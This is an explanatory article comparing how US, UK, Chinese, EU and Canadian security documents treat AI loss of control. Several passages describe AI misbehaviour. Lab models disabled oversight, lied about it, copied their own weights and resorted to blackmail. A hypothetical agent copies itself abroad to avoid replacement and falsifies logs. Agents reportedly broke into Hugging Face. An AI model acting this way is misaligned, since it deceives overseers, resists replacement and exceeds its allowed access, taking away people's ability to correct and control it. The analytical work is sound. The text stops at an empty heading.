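# AI Loss of Control in National Security Threat Assessments

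## How governments assess threats, and what loss of control means

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, founding figures of computing, raised the possibility decades before any machine could have caused it. Governments now consider it too. They keep standing lists of possible threats to their countries in intelligence estimates, defence risk assessments, national risk registers and national security strategies. Most of these lists were developed for enemies who mean harm, or for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents with a record of past cases. An AI system that escapes human control does not clearly fit either group. Officials and researchers disagree about which list, if any, should include it, and much of the disagreement is about what each list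 is for.

### Four kinds of document

An intelligence estimate is a forward-looking judgment agreed among a country's intelligence agencies, with a stated level of confidence. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, drafts the most formal ones, the National Intelligence Estimates. Representatives of the agencies review the draft together, and an agency that disagrees can record its dissent in the text. The estimates go to the president, senior officials and the committees of Congress that oversee intelligence. They often look several years ahead, and nearly all stay secret.

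The public counterpart to these papers is the Annual Threat Assessment, which a 2020 law requires for Congress. The same council prepares it with all the agencies. In the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) focused on direct and serious threats over roughly the next year, but also allowed for cases where early attention might prevent something worse later. The assessment uses standard terms for likelihood. For example, instability in Cuba and Haiti will "almost certainly" continue in 2026, and official border crossings "probably" remain the main route for drugs from Mexico. Under the agencies' common standard, "probably" means a chance of about 55 to 80 per cent, and "almost certainly" means 95 per cent or more.

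The assessment covers the American homeland first, then technology, then domains such as space, cyber and weapons of mass destruction, and finally regions of the world. Under almost every heading, the entries concern actors, such as a named cartel, a terrorist group or a foreign government. The foreword describes the job of intelligence as warning of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities". Natural events appear indirectly, as when the migration section lists extreme weather as one reason people may leave Central America. The document does not commit anyone to spending, though agency heads present it to the committees that authorise their budgets.

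Defence ministries ask a narrower question, which is whether the armed forces can do what the country's strategy expects of them. The American example is the Chairman's Risk Assessment. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military adviser, prepares it every year and sends it to Congress, in classified form, through the Secretary of Defense. It distinguishes risk to strategy, to mission and to force:

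- Risk to strategy is the danger that events defeat the national aims which the strategy exists to protect.
- Risk to mission is the danger that the forces fail at a particular task, such as defending an ally under an existing war plan.
- Risk to force is the danger that the services cannot recruit, train, equip and sustain the units that those tasks require.

Reducing the risk to a mission can increase the risk to the force. Keeping an aircraft carrier at sea for three extra months lowers the risk to a mission in that region, but it raises the risk to the force because repairs are delayed and tired crew members leave. Assessors include a danger because of what it would do to an aim, a plan or a unit, and in principle it matters little who or what causes it. This kind of assessment is also more closely tied to spending than an intelligence estimate is. If the Chairman reports a significant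 risk, the law requires the Secretary to send Congress a plan for reducing it.

A national risk register is a government's published list of possible emergencies, scored by likelihood and impact. Britain's is the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register*, the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The register covers 89 risks in nine themes. To be included, a risk must be able to do substantial damage to the country's safety, security or critical systems at a national level. The department responsible for each risk develops a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the most severe version that planners consider plausible enough to prepare for. Assessors look about two years ahead for malicious risks and five years ahead for the rest. Emergency planners in councils, hospitals, police forces and utility companies use the register to decide what to rehearse and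 what to stock.

A national security strategy starts from what a government wants and sets out how it intends to get it. Dangers appear mainly as obstacles to those goals, and the document is organised by national interest, region and policy instrument. In the United States, the National Security Council staff drafts the text and the president issues it. Federal law calls for one every year, but since 2001 presidents have issued about one per term. The US Code (2017) requires the Secretary of Defense to produce a separate National Defense Strategy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to advise on both documents. The national security strategy allocates no money. It takes effect through the defence strategy, which guides military planning and budget requests, and through officials who cite it when seeking resources for something it mentions.

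Threat assessments inform national strategy, but strategy also shapes the assessments. Which threats they include depends partly on the current government's existing priorities. The foreword to the 2026 threat assessment, for example, cites the president's National Security Strategy to support the view that American advantages make some threats to the homeland less acute. It also cautions against treating every problem in the world as equally important to the United States.

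### Threats and hazards

In intelligence work, a threat is a danger from an actor, usually judged by the actor's capability and intent. A hazard is a danger without hostile intent. The Cabinet Office makes this distinction when it separates malicious threats, which come from people who seek to harm the country, from accidents and natural hazards. People cause many hazards too, so a badly maintained chemical plant is a hazard even if every fault in it is human-made, because nobody intended harm.

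Whether a danger is labelled a threat or a hazard affects what evidence governments use and how they respond. An agency studying a threat tries to find out what an adversary wants and can do, and it has to expect the adversary to hide and to change plans once defences improve. A flood involves no adversary, so hydrologists can estimate its likelihood from a century of measurements, and the government can spend its money on barriers and pumps without gathering intelligence. The distinction matters less once the harm has happened. A hospital without electricity needs generators whether a storm or a saboteur brought down the line. This is one reason a risk register can include both kinds of danger, while a threat assessment mostly covers threats.

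AI researchers use "hazard" more loosely than security officials do. The glossary of the main international review of AI risks applies the word to any event or activity that could cause harm, which would include a terrorist attack. Security officials and AI specialists can therefore misunderstand each other without noticing.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

That review is the International AI Safety Report, which governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can perform many kinds of task) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

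Malicious use, or misuse, is harm done by a person or state that uses an AI system as a tool. For example, a criminal gang might have an AI system write code to break into a hospital's network, and then demand a ransom. The gang intends the harm, and the system does what the gang asks.

Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two routes to it. In the first, developers reward something that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, researchers trained AI systems on people's feedback about their answers. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were right, but the answers were no more accurate. In the second route, a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same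 place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Tests have also found more worrying behaviour. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 cited a study in which researchers gave AI models harmless business goals inside an imaginary company. Under pressure, some of the models resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands.

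None of these cases amounts to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 defines it more broadly. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel uses the term wherever people cannot reliably steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Only the first definition requires the loss to be nearly irreversible. That may suit a planner preparing for catastrophe, but it is a drawback for early warning, because a warning is of little use by the time an event meets the definition.

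Loss of control is also distinct from its possible consequences. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Some experts think loss of control over AI could end in human extinction and others find that implausible, but the definition doesn't assume either view. An AI system could also do catastrophic damage while fully under a hostile state's control. Definitions differ on whether harm has to follow from loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that applies safety engineering methods to AI, describes one approach that counts loss of control as a harm in itself, alongside loss of life or money.

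Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would all have to hold for a severe loss of control. The AI system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision, has far more opportunity than a customer-service chatbot if its operators let it rent computers and run code on them.

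### Passive and active loss

In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight even though the system does nothing to resist them. The House of Lords Library lists the usual reasons: decisions become too opaque, complex or fast to follow; competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise; and staff trust the system's recommendations too much.

Suppose a national electricity operator lets an AI system balance supply and demand. At first engineers check each decision. The system is nearly always right, so they check fewer, and the operator does not replace the engineers who retire. Ten years later the system begins to cut power to certain districts on cold evenings. Nobody can explain why, and nobody on the staff knows how to run the grid by hand. The operator could still switch the system off, but doing so would black out the country.

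The point at which control was lost in such a case is hard to identify, partly because handing over decisions can itself be a way of exercising control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that includes "delegated control", in which a system acts on its prediction of what people would approve of, without waiting for commands. A minister who delegates to a civil servant is still in charge as long as the minister can find out what the civil servant did and take the job back, but the electricity operator can no longer do either.

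There is small-scale evidence for the mechanism. Three months after one group of clinicians began working with AI support, their ability to find tumours without it had fallen by about 6 per cent. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Bengio and colleagues report both results as evidence about individual judgment, which falls far short of showing that an institution could lose the ability to govern itself. The *International AI Safety Report* had noted that passive scenarios received particularly little study. The loss-of-control chapter in its 2026 edition covers only active loss, apart from a footnote on passive loss. A chapter on human autonomy partly covers similar scenarios, but the report classes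 that chapter under systemic risks and active loss under malfunctions.

In active loss of control, the AI system's behavior undermines oversight. Suppose a cloud-computing company tells an AI agent to keep a service running without interruption. The agent finds a message about plans to replace it. It copies itself to rented servers abroad and edits the activity logs so that the copying looks like routine maintenance. When the engineers notice and shut down the original, the copies keep working, and some have already made further copies.

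Researchers have produced parts of this scenario in laboratory tests. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Bengio and colleagues judged in a February 2026 review that such behaviour appeared only in rudimentary form, and that models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

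That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's first lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. People stopped the incident, so it does not meet the stricter definition of loss of control. It is less clear whether it meets the panel's own definition, which depends on whether people can reliably stop such a system, because the panel found no assurance that they can.

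Two other distinctions are independent of this one. The first is speed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* notes that some researchers picture a sudden, decisive event and others a process that accumulates over years. A planner can write a worst-case scenario for an agent that seizes a payments network overnight. The electricity operator's small concessions over a decade include no such event, and assessors looking one year ahead might find little to report in any single year.

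The second is human intent. Active loss is unintentional when no person meant it to happen. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* applies the word "unintentional" to the humans, not the AI. But someone could also build or instruct a system to escape control. Bengio and colleagues mention malice as a motive, as well as the belief that humans should have less control over AI, which some people may come to hold as they grow attached to the systems they use. Such a case begins as misuse, and an intelligence agency could in principle identify and watch the culprit. If the system then escapes the culprit's control too, arresting that person would no longer end the danger.

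## What official documents now say about AI loss of control

Neither the American threat assessment of March 2026 nor Britain's 2025 risk register has an entry for loss of control, though both discuss AI. The American agencies write about AI mostly as a contest with China, while British officials class it as a slow pressure on society and the economy. Most official statements about AI systems escaping human control appear in Senate testimony, speeches by the heads of MI5 and MI6 (Britain's domestic and foreign intelligence services), a minister's written answer, and frameworks for AI developers issued in Brussels and Beijing.

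### The American threat assessment

The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment gives AI its own heading in a chapter on technology that also covers quantum computing. The chapter opens with the competition for technological leadership, which is also the subject of most of the AI section. The U.S. Intelligence Community describes American leadership in AI as a first-mover advantage and says progress by other powers is challenging it. It says advanced chips matter because few regions can design and make them. It judges China the most capable competitor, with a large pool of talent, extensive data, government funding and growing partnerships abroad, and says China aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030.

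Two sentences in the section concern control. One closes the paragraph that introduces generative AI. After remarking that worldwide interest in the technology shows no sign of slowing, the agencies write that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how AI is used. Here they state what ought to happen, with no term for likelihood. Most of the assessment consists of judgments about what is happening or will happen, often with one of the standard likelihood terms. The agencies do not name anyone who might lose control or describe how it might happen.

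The other sentence follows a list of military and intelligence uses, which include influencing targeting, designing weapons, giving uncrewed vehicles more autonomy and analysing very large datasets. The agencies write that these uses "require careful human engineering to appropriately mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them broadly. That risk could mean that a drone or a targeting aid acts beyond what its operators authorised, which is a weapons-safety problem inside one's own forces, or more broadly that any AI system acts outside human control. The narrower reading fits the text better, because the sentence refers back to the listed uses, and the list includes greater autonomy for uncrewed vehicles as one of AI's benefits. The remedy also suggests the narrower reading, since it is a job for the engineers who build the systems and gives an intelligence agency little to collect.

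On the same page, the agencies write a fuller entry about a quantum computer powerful enough to break current encryption, which they say no country has built. They explain what it would expose, including financial, health and government records. They call the timeframe unclear and list the technical obstacles that make it so. An entry on loss of control could likewise describe the danger, trace its consequences and admit that the timing is uncertain. However, a quantum computer would belong to someone, and the agencies discuss it as an advantage for whichever country builds one early.

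Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, used stronger language when she presented the assessment to the Senate. In the statement published by her office, ODNI (2026), she called it critical for humans to remain in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This wording describes machines as a threat to American interests, as the assessment elsewhere describes hostile states and cartels. She did not say whose machines she meant, and the sentence would cover both an enemy's autonomous weapons and an American company's runaway agent. She then discussed China's ambitions and the use of AI on the battlefield. She also told senators that AI adoption at scale would pose risks even if China overtook the United States.

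It is hard to know how much weight to give the phrase. ODNI describes the briefing as the intelligence community's assessment, so the phrase was more than a personal aside. But the written report, which all the agencies helped to prepare, uses milder words. Misuse also got more attention in the hearing than in the report. Gabbard said that AI would probably speed up cyber threats and cited an August 2025 case in which attackers used an AI tool to extort government bodies, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. The report's cyber section does not mention AI.

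The U.S. Intelligence Community's threat assessment uses information available on 14 March 2026, some months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The next edition will be the first that could reflect that incident.

The 2026 text still goes further on human control than the two editions before it. In 2024 the agencies warned, under a heading on disruptive technology, that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could set norms and prevent dangerous outcomes, but they included no entry on loss of control. In 2025 they organised the assessment around criminals, terrorists and four rival states, and discussed AI mainly in the pages on China. The separate heading for AI is therefore recent, and headings can be dropped, as the 2026 edition has none for climate change.

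### Other American documents

The Department of Homeland Security writes its own Homeland Threat Assessment for state and local officials, businesses and the public. The 2025 edition, published in October 2024, describes AI as a tool that hostile states, criminals and extremists use, for example to produce propaganda or improve malware. This focus on misuse suits a document about who might attack the country and how.

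The strategies have even less to do with loss of control. The National Security Strategy of late 2025 aims for American technology and standards to lead the world in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon released in January 2026, mentions AI mainly as a technology that can help expand arms production. An administration that aims to win an AI race will tend to see a rival's progress as the main obstacle.

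A 2022 US law required the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks, and the research organisation RAND did the work. Its October 2024 report groups AI with asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and nuclear war. Of those other hazards, only nuclear war requires an enemy. However, the report was a commissioned study, and the intelligence agencies do not update it each year as they do the threat assessment.

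### Britain's registers

British officials classify risks by how fast they unfold as well as by whether anyone intends them. An acute risk is an event severe enough to require an emergency response. A chronic risk is a longer-term challenge that erodes the economy, the community, the way of life or national security. The 2025 National Risk Register deals with acute risks and refers to AI as a chronic one. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science prepared together, gives a fuller account. It covers 26 risks in seven themes, including AI, climate change, antibiotic resistance and an ageing population.

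The analysis does not use the usual estimates of probability and impact, which were considered less effective for systemic and lasting dangers. It is based instead on a literature review, workshops on possible futures, and a map of how the risks might worsen one another. Other departments and academics were also asked to challenge its findings. Its entries therefore have no scores that a reader could compare with those for a flood or a terrorist attack.

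The AI entry is four pages long. Its definition names three enduring challenges: progress that outpaces safety measures, misuse, and disruption to society and the economy. The evidence section covers biased decisions, privacy, copyright, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, job losses and the fall in income tax revenue that could follow. It also describes data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful data in a training set to skew the system's output. The entry predicts that easier access to AI will help less sophisticated attackers, and it raises the possibility of an arms race between states. A diagram connects AI to seven other risks. In five of these connections, people use AI to do harm, as when a gang evades detection or an attacker designs a biological weapon. Of the other two, one concerns bias and job losses, and the other concerns the growing power of large technology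 companies.

The entry does not mention loss of control, and its closest phrase is about outpacing safety measures. Leaving out active loss is understandable, since an AI agent that copies itself to foreign servers over a weekend would be an acute event rather than a long-term one. It is odder that passive loss is missing, because an institution that hands over more decisions each year until it can no longer take them back is a good example of a long-term challenge that erodes a way of life. The entry does mention deskilling, but only as something that might open some jobs to more people.

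The entry also lists the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, as an example of Britain's efforts to reduce the risk. Part of the institute's work addresses loss of control, which the entry omits. According to the House of Lords Library, the institute's control team designs and tests procedures to stop AI systems from undermining human control, including one kind in which AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour and people then audit it. Another team funds research on aligning AI systems with human intentions. In a December 2025 report, the institute judged that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade control were improving.

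### The answer of February 2026

On 20 February 2026, the Cabinet Office was asked in a written question whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied five days later in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), neither promising an entry nor ruling one out. He wrote that the government keeps all the risks in the register under review so that it has the most appropriate scenarios for emergency preparedness. He added that AI already appears in the 2025 register, as a chronic risk, and in the Chronic Risks Analysis.

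The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI Risk Register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis described the register as covering the full spectrum of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. British officials have therefore recorded these scenarios in a specialist register instead of the one that emergency planners across the country use.

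Jarvis's answer does not show how seriously the science department takes these scenarios. He gave no likelihood, impact or description for any of them, and a register meant to cover everything will include scenarios its owners consider remote. He also did not explain why a scenario in the department's register is absent from the national one. His answer is compatible with at least two possible reasons. The national register is for events that need an emergency response, and officials may not yet have a scenario they think councils and hospitals could plan around. They may also consider the scenario too unlikely.

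The science department set up a unit for this work, the Central AI Risk Function, in autumn 2023. According to the House of Lords Library, the unit works with the AI Security Institute to coordinate efforts to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control. The government also commissioned RAND Europe to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. In July 2025 the researchers recommended that governments and developers agree on a clear definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, which suggests that officials did not yet share a definition. Ministerial responsibilities have changed since the February answer, and by October 2026 the AI minister's department was called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

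Other British papers mention loss of control in passing or not at all. The UK Government cites its 2025 National Security Strategy on AI's large opportunities and the "serious and novel security risks" that could emerge from it. That phrase is broad enough to include loss of control but does not mention it explicitly. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 treats AI mainly as a capability and recommends a prompt shift towards more autonomy and AI in the conventional forces.

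The clearest written British commitment is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which predates all of these documents and is shared with the other governments at the AI Safety Summit. It says that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It treats misuse and loss of control as separate dangers, but it was a diplomatic statement and did not place either in a list of national emergencies.

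### The speeches of Britain's intelligence chiefs

In his annual public threat update on 16 October 2025, MI5 Director General Sir Ken McCallum first described terrorists using AI for propaganda and to scout targets, and states using it to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, 2025). He then turned to AI systems themselves. The Independent quotes him as saying that MI5 had spent a century out-innovating "our human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries", and that it also had to consider "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

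He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype and scaremongering. He described the dangers as "potential future risks", in contrast to "today's threats". He said he was not forecasting film plots and was broadly optimistic about technology. He added that AI might never "mean" harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. A threat normally involves hostile intent, and he was describing a danger that might not. The House of Lords Library quotes the passage at length but introduces it by calling loss of control a "potential future threat". The change from "risk" to "threat" may be accidental, but it shows how easily a risk raised in a threat update can be reported as a threat.

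McCallum said that MI5, GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) and the AI Security Institute should be thinking about what defending the country might require in the years ahead. He did not announce a new unit or estimate how likely loss of control is.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted McCallum's speech in a question for short debate on 8 January 2026, which asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had already given the government's position in a written answer in December, saying that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it warranted close attention. The answer did not adopt the experts' estimate of the risk as the government's own.

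By the next threat update, on 13 October 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and McCallum's language had changed. A year earlier he had spoken of systems that might evade control. Now he said that people had never before had to deal with "an actor which is smarter than we are" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). Intelligence agencies use "actor" for whoever is behind a threat. McCallum did not say in that sentence what such an actor would want, so it is not a finding that AI systems are hostile. On the day of the speech, OpenAI told a committee of MPs that it could not assure them there would be no more incidents with rogue AI.

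News organisations disagreed about the speech's main subject. The Reuters summary, carried by Al-Monitor as *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), lists the misuse of AI first, with bioweapons as the greatest concern, and then AI as a risk in itself. The CNN account, carried by Egypt Independent as *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), presents AI as something that strengthens states and terrorists, and quotes McCallum on the help it may give to "comparatively low sophistication actors". The speech supports both accounts. Most of his examples were of misuse, including terrorists whom MI5 had caught trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

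This time McCallum also announced a new institution, the AI Threat Assessment Centre, which sits inside MI5 and includes specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute. It is MI5's third such centre, after those for terrorism and state threats. Khanna reported in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) that it will produce all-source assessments, which combine secret intelligence with open information, and will "separate the bluster from the realities". Asked how it would work, McCallum said it would give the government a single version of the truth, so that departments do not offer competing ones.

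That could matter for loss of control, because British departments already describe the risk differently. The science department's register includes loss of control scenarios, the Cabinet Office describes a chronic risk that omits them, and MI5 describes an actor smarter than people. McCallum's description of the centre's job doesn't specify whether its analysts will assess AI systems themselves or only the people who use them. The two older centres study people and organisations with intentions, while the AI Security Institute's experts are used to studying how AI systems behave.

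Ministers also began talking about control that autumn. The day before the MI5 speech, Narayan (2026) promised "machines that leave us, human beings, in charge" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He said the Prime Minister had given him a seat at the cabinet table because of AI's importance, that the government would legislate wherever necessary, and that Britain would make AI a central focus of its G20 presidency in 2027.

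On 1 December, Woollacott reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wanted urgent international agreement. He was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors and people are no longer involved. His account of how control might be lost is more specific than any in the published risk documents.

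Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, spoke four days later at the Doha Forum in Qatar, where she warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI and of broad cyber disruption coming. According to the Associated Press story in SecurityWeek, *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026), she urged developers to open their laboratories and technologies to testing and to keep humans involved in all key decisions. The AFP report in Gulf News, *Could AI escape human control?*, lists human control, critical infrastructure and encryption among the things she thought AI could threaten. *MI6 Chief Warns Humanity Could Lose Control of Artificial Intelligence* (The Intellectualist, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on Sky News reporting, adds that she called for crisis hotlines with China. Hotlines help manage dangers that neither side intends, so she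 was treating China as a partner in dealing with the problem. The American threat assessment, nine months earlier, had presented China almost entirely as a competitor.

A speech is quicker to write than an assessment, and its author does not have to get other departments to agree on a scenario or defend a score. This may be why the agency heads' statements have changed more in fourteen months than the registers have. Speeches are also weaker evidence of what the British government as a whole has concluded, because other departments do not have to agree to them.

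### China, the European Union and Canada

Chinese officials have written about loss of control more directly than American ones. In September 2024, a national standards committee working under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the first AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework describes a possible future in which AI systems acquire outside resources, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, issued in September 2025, added preventing loss of control to the guiding principles. The framework also uses "loss of control" to mean the uncontrolled spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is a matter of misuse. Counting uses of the phrase would therefore overstate the attention given to AI systems escaping control.

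The framework is guidance for developers, users and regulators, and it does not rank national dangers. China's national emergency response plan is closer to a risk register. The State Council, the country's cabinet, added AI safety when it revised the plan in early 2025. The plan also covers epidemics and cyberattacks. It addresses AI risks in general and describes no loss-of-control scenario.

The European Union has the most precise wording. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted it, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, names four systemic risks that companies must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation.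 The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the possible sources.

The code is the only one of these documents that gives loss of control equal standing with misuse. Unlike the others, it makes the company that built the model responsible for estimating the risk and deciding whether it is acceptable, under the Commission's supervision. The code doesn't require any European intelligence service to assess the risk, and it contains no guidance for civil protection agencies on what to prepare for.

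In 2024 Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office, included "Artificial intelligence runs wild" in a list of possible disruptions. The title can mislead, because the text describes AI spreading so quickly that society cannot keep up and people don't understand where or how others are using it. That resembles the early stages of passive loss of control, with no system that resists its operators. The office presents its disruptions as possibilities rather than forecasts.

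The table lists the main texts by date. "Category" means the group in which each text places AI or loss of control, whether or not it uses a formal label.

| Document | Date | Wording on control | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register, Britain | 2025 | Refers to AI in general; no loss-of-control scenario | Chronic risk |
| Chronic Risks Analysis, UK Government | 2025 | Progress "outpacing safety measures"; loss of control not named | Chronic risk, under technology and cyber security |
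| Code of practice for general-purpose AI, European Union | July 2025 | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Systemic risk that companies must assess |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, China | September 2025 | Preventing loss of control is a guiding principle | Technology safety risk |
| MI5 threat update, as quoted by the House of Lords Library | 16 October 2025 | AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" | Potential future risk, apart from today's threats |
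| Written answer, Jarvis | 25 February 2026 | The science department's register includes loss-of-control scenarios | Entry in a specialist AI register |
| Annual Threat Assessment, U.S. Intelligence Community | March 2026 | Humans should "maintain control of the machines"; "risk of AI autonomy" | Technological challenge, mainly competition with China |
| Senate statement, ODNI | 2026 | Machines that may "autonomously violate" American interests | Technological challenge, in the language of threats |
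| MI5 threat update, as quoted by Constantin | 13 October 2026 | "An actor which is smarter than we are" | Risk in itself, alongside misuse |
| MI6 speech in Doha, as reported by SecurityWeek and Gulf News | 5 December 2026 | "Potentially catastrophic risks", including to human control | International security risk |

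## Why misaligned AI fits the usual definition of a threat poorly

McCallum's description of AI as an "actor" in October 2026 raised the usual questions about capability and intent. A misaligned AI system may be very capable without wanting to hurt anyone. It may also come from a company that intelligence analysts have little legal power to watch.

### The two standard tests

In a 1958 paper on Cold War disarmament, the American political scientist J. David Singer expressed the first test as a formula in which perceived threat equals estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. Greenhough notes in *The origin of threat assessment* that the result is zero if either factor is zero. The Soviet threat ended because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed, even though the weapons remained.

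Singer was describing what agencies already did. In *Rethinking Threat*, Vandepeer (2011) found the same two ideas, capability and intent, in American, British and Australian intelligence papers from the 1940s and 1950s, and in American and Australian law. The US National Security Act defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and people, and about international terrorism. The Australian statutes use almost the same words. A 1994 British act refers to the actions or intentions of people outside the British Islands, but not to their capabilities. None of these definitions obviously covers software that acts for nobody.

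Analysts seldom put numbers into Singer's formula, but it guides what they look for. Even before anyone tried to apply it to AI, Vandepeer argued that it was too simple for human groups. Agencies developed the approach for clearly defined states, then applied it with little change to terrorists, who are much harder to identify and measure. He tested it against the attacks of September 2001, the Bali bombings of 2002 and the London bombings of 2005.

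Officials who protect buildings and infrastructure use a wider formula, in which risk equals threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. According to the Department of Homeland Security's glossary of risk terms for its own staff (DHS, 2010), the threat of an attack is the likelihood that someone attempts it, and vulnerability is the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. Consequence is the effect of the attack, commonly measured in human, economic, psychological and mission terms.

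In the glossary's worked example, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone attacks a system, a 10 per cent chance that staff fail to stop the attack, and a 30 per cent chance that the security equipment fails too. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15 per cent. A natural disaster, which has a 20 per cent chance, appears on a separate branch of the diagram because nobody has to attempt it.

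*Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the think tank the Federation of American Scientists, applies the wider formula to AI. The report followed workshops with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology. FLI also funded the work. The federation treats the formula as a rule of thumb for seeing where officials can intervene. Vaccination, for example, greatly reduced the risk from polio by leaving fewer people susceptible, although the virus still exists. The formula covers polio even though the virus has no intent, so it can accommodate a danger without an enemy more easily than Singer's can.

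### A runaway agent in both tests

In one version of the earlier example, an American company's AI agent copies itself to servers abroad because its instructions are to keep a cloud service running. The copies steal from customers' accounts to pay for the servers. They interfere when engineers try to remove them, and a network that several hospitals depend on fails.

Analysts using Singer's formula could describe the agent's capability well, since it can copy itself, steal money and hide its tracks. They would have trouble with its intent, because it has no wish to harm the hospitals or the United States. If they count only hostile intent, the formula gives a threat of zero even though the hospitals are offline. If they count any goal as intent, the agent qualifies, but so does every harmless agent a company has told to keep a service running.

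The wider formula does better on two of its three factors. Analysts can estimate the harm to patients and list the vulnerabilities, such as poor monitoring and an agent with permission to rent computers. The third factor, the likelihood that someone attempts an attack, is hard to apply because no person attempts one. The natural-disaster branch doesn't fit either, because the agent edits activity logs, which a natural disaster cannot do.

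The factors also stop being separate. The Federation of American Scientists warns that weak oversight of a powerful AI system could lead to a loss of control, after which the system itself becomes a threat. The same weakness then affects both the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds. Suppose, as in the glossary, that there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent tries to escape, but that it now waits until the staff and the equipment are both failing. Every attempt then succeeds, so the chance of a successful escape is 5 per cent, more than thirty times the original figure.

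Terrorists who study a building's guards cause the same error, and the federation cites earlier work that criticized the formula because attackers adapt. The agent adapts like an adversary, although it started as a product fault.

### Goals without hostility

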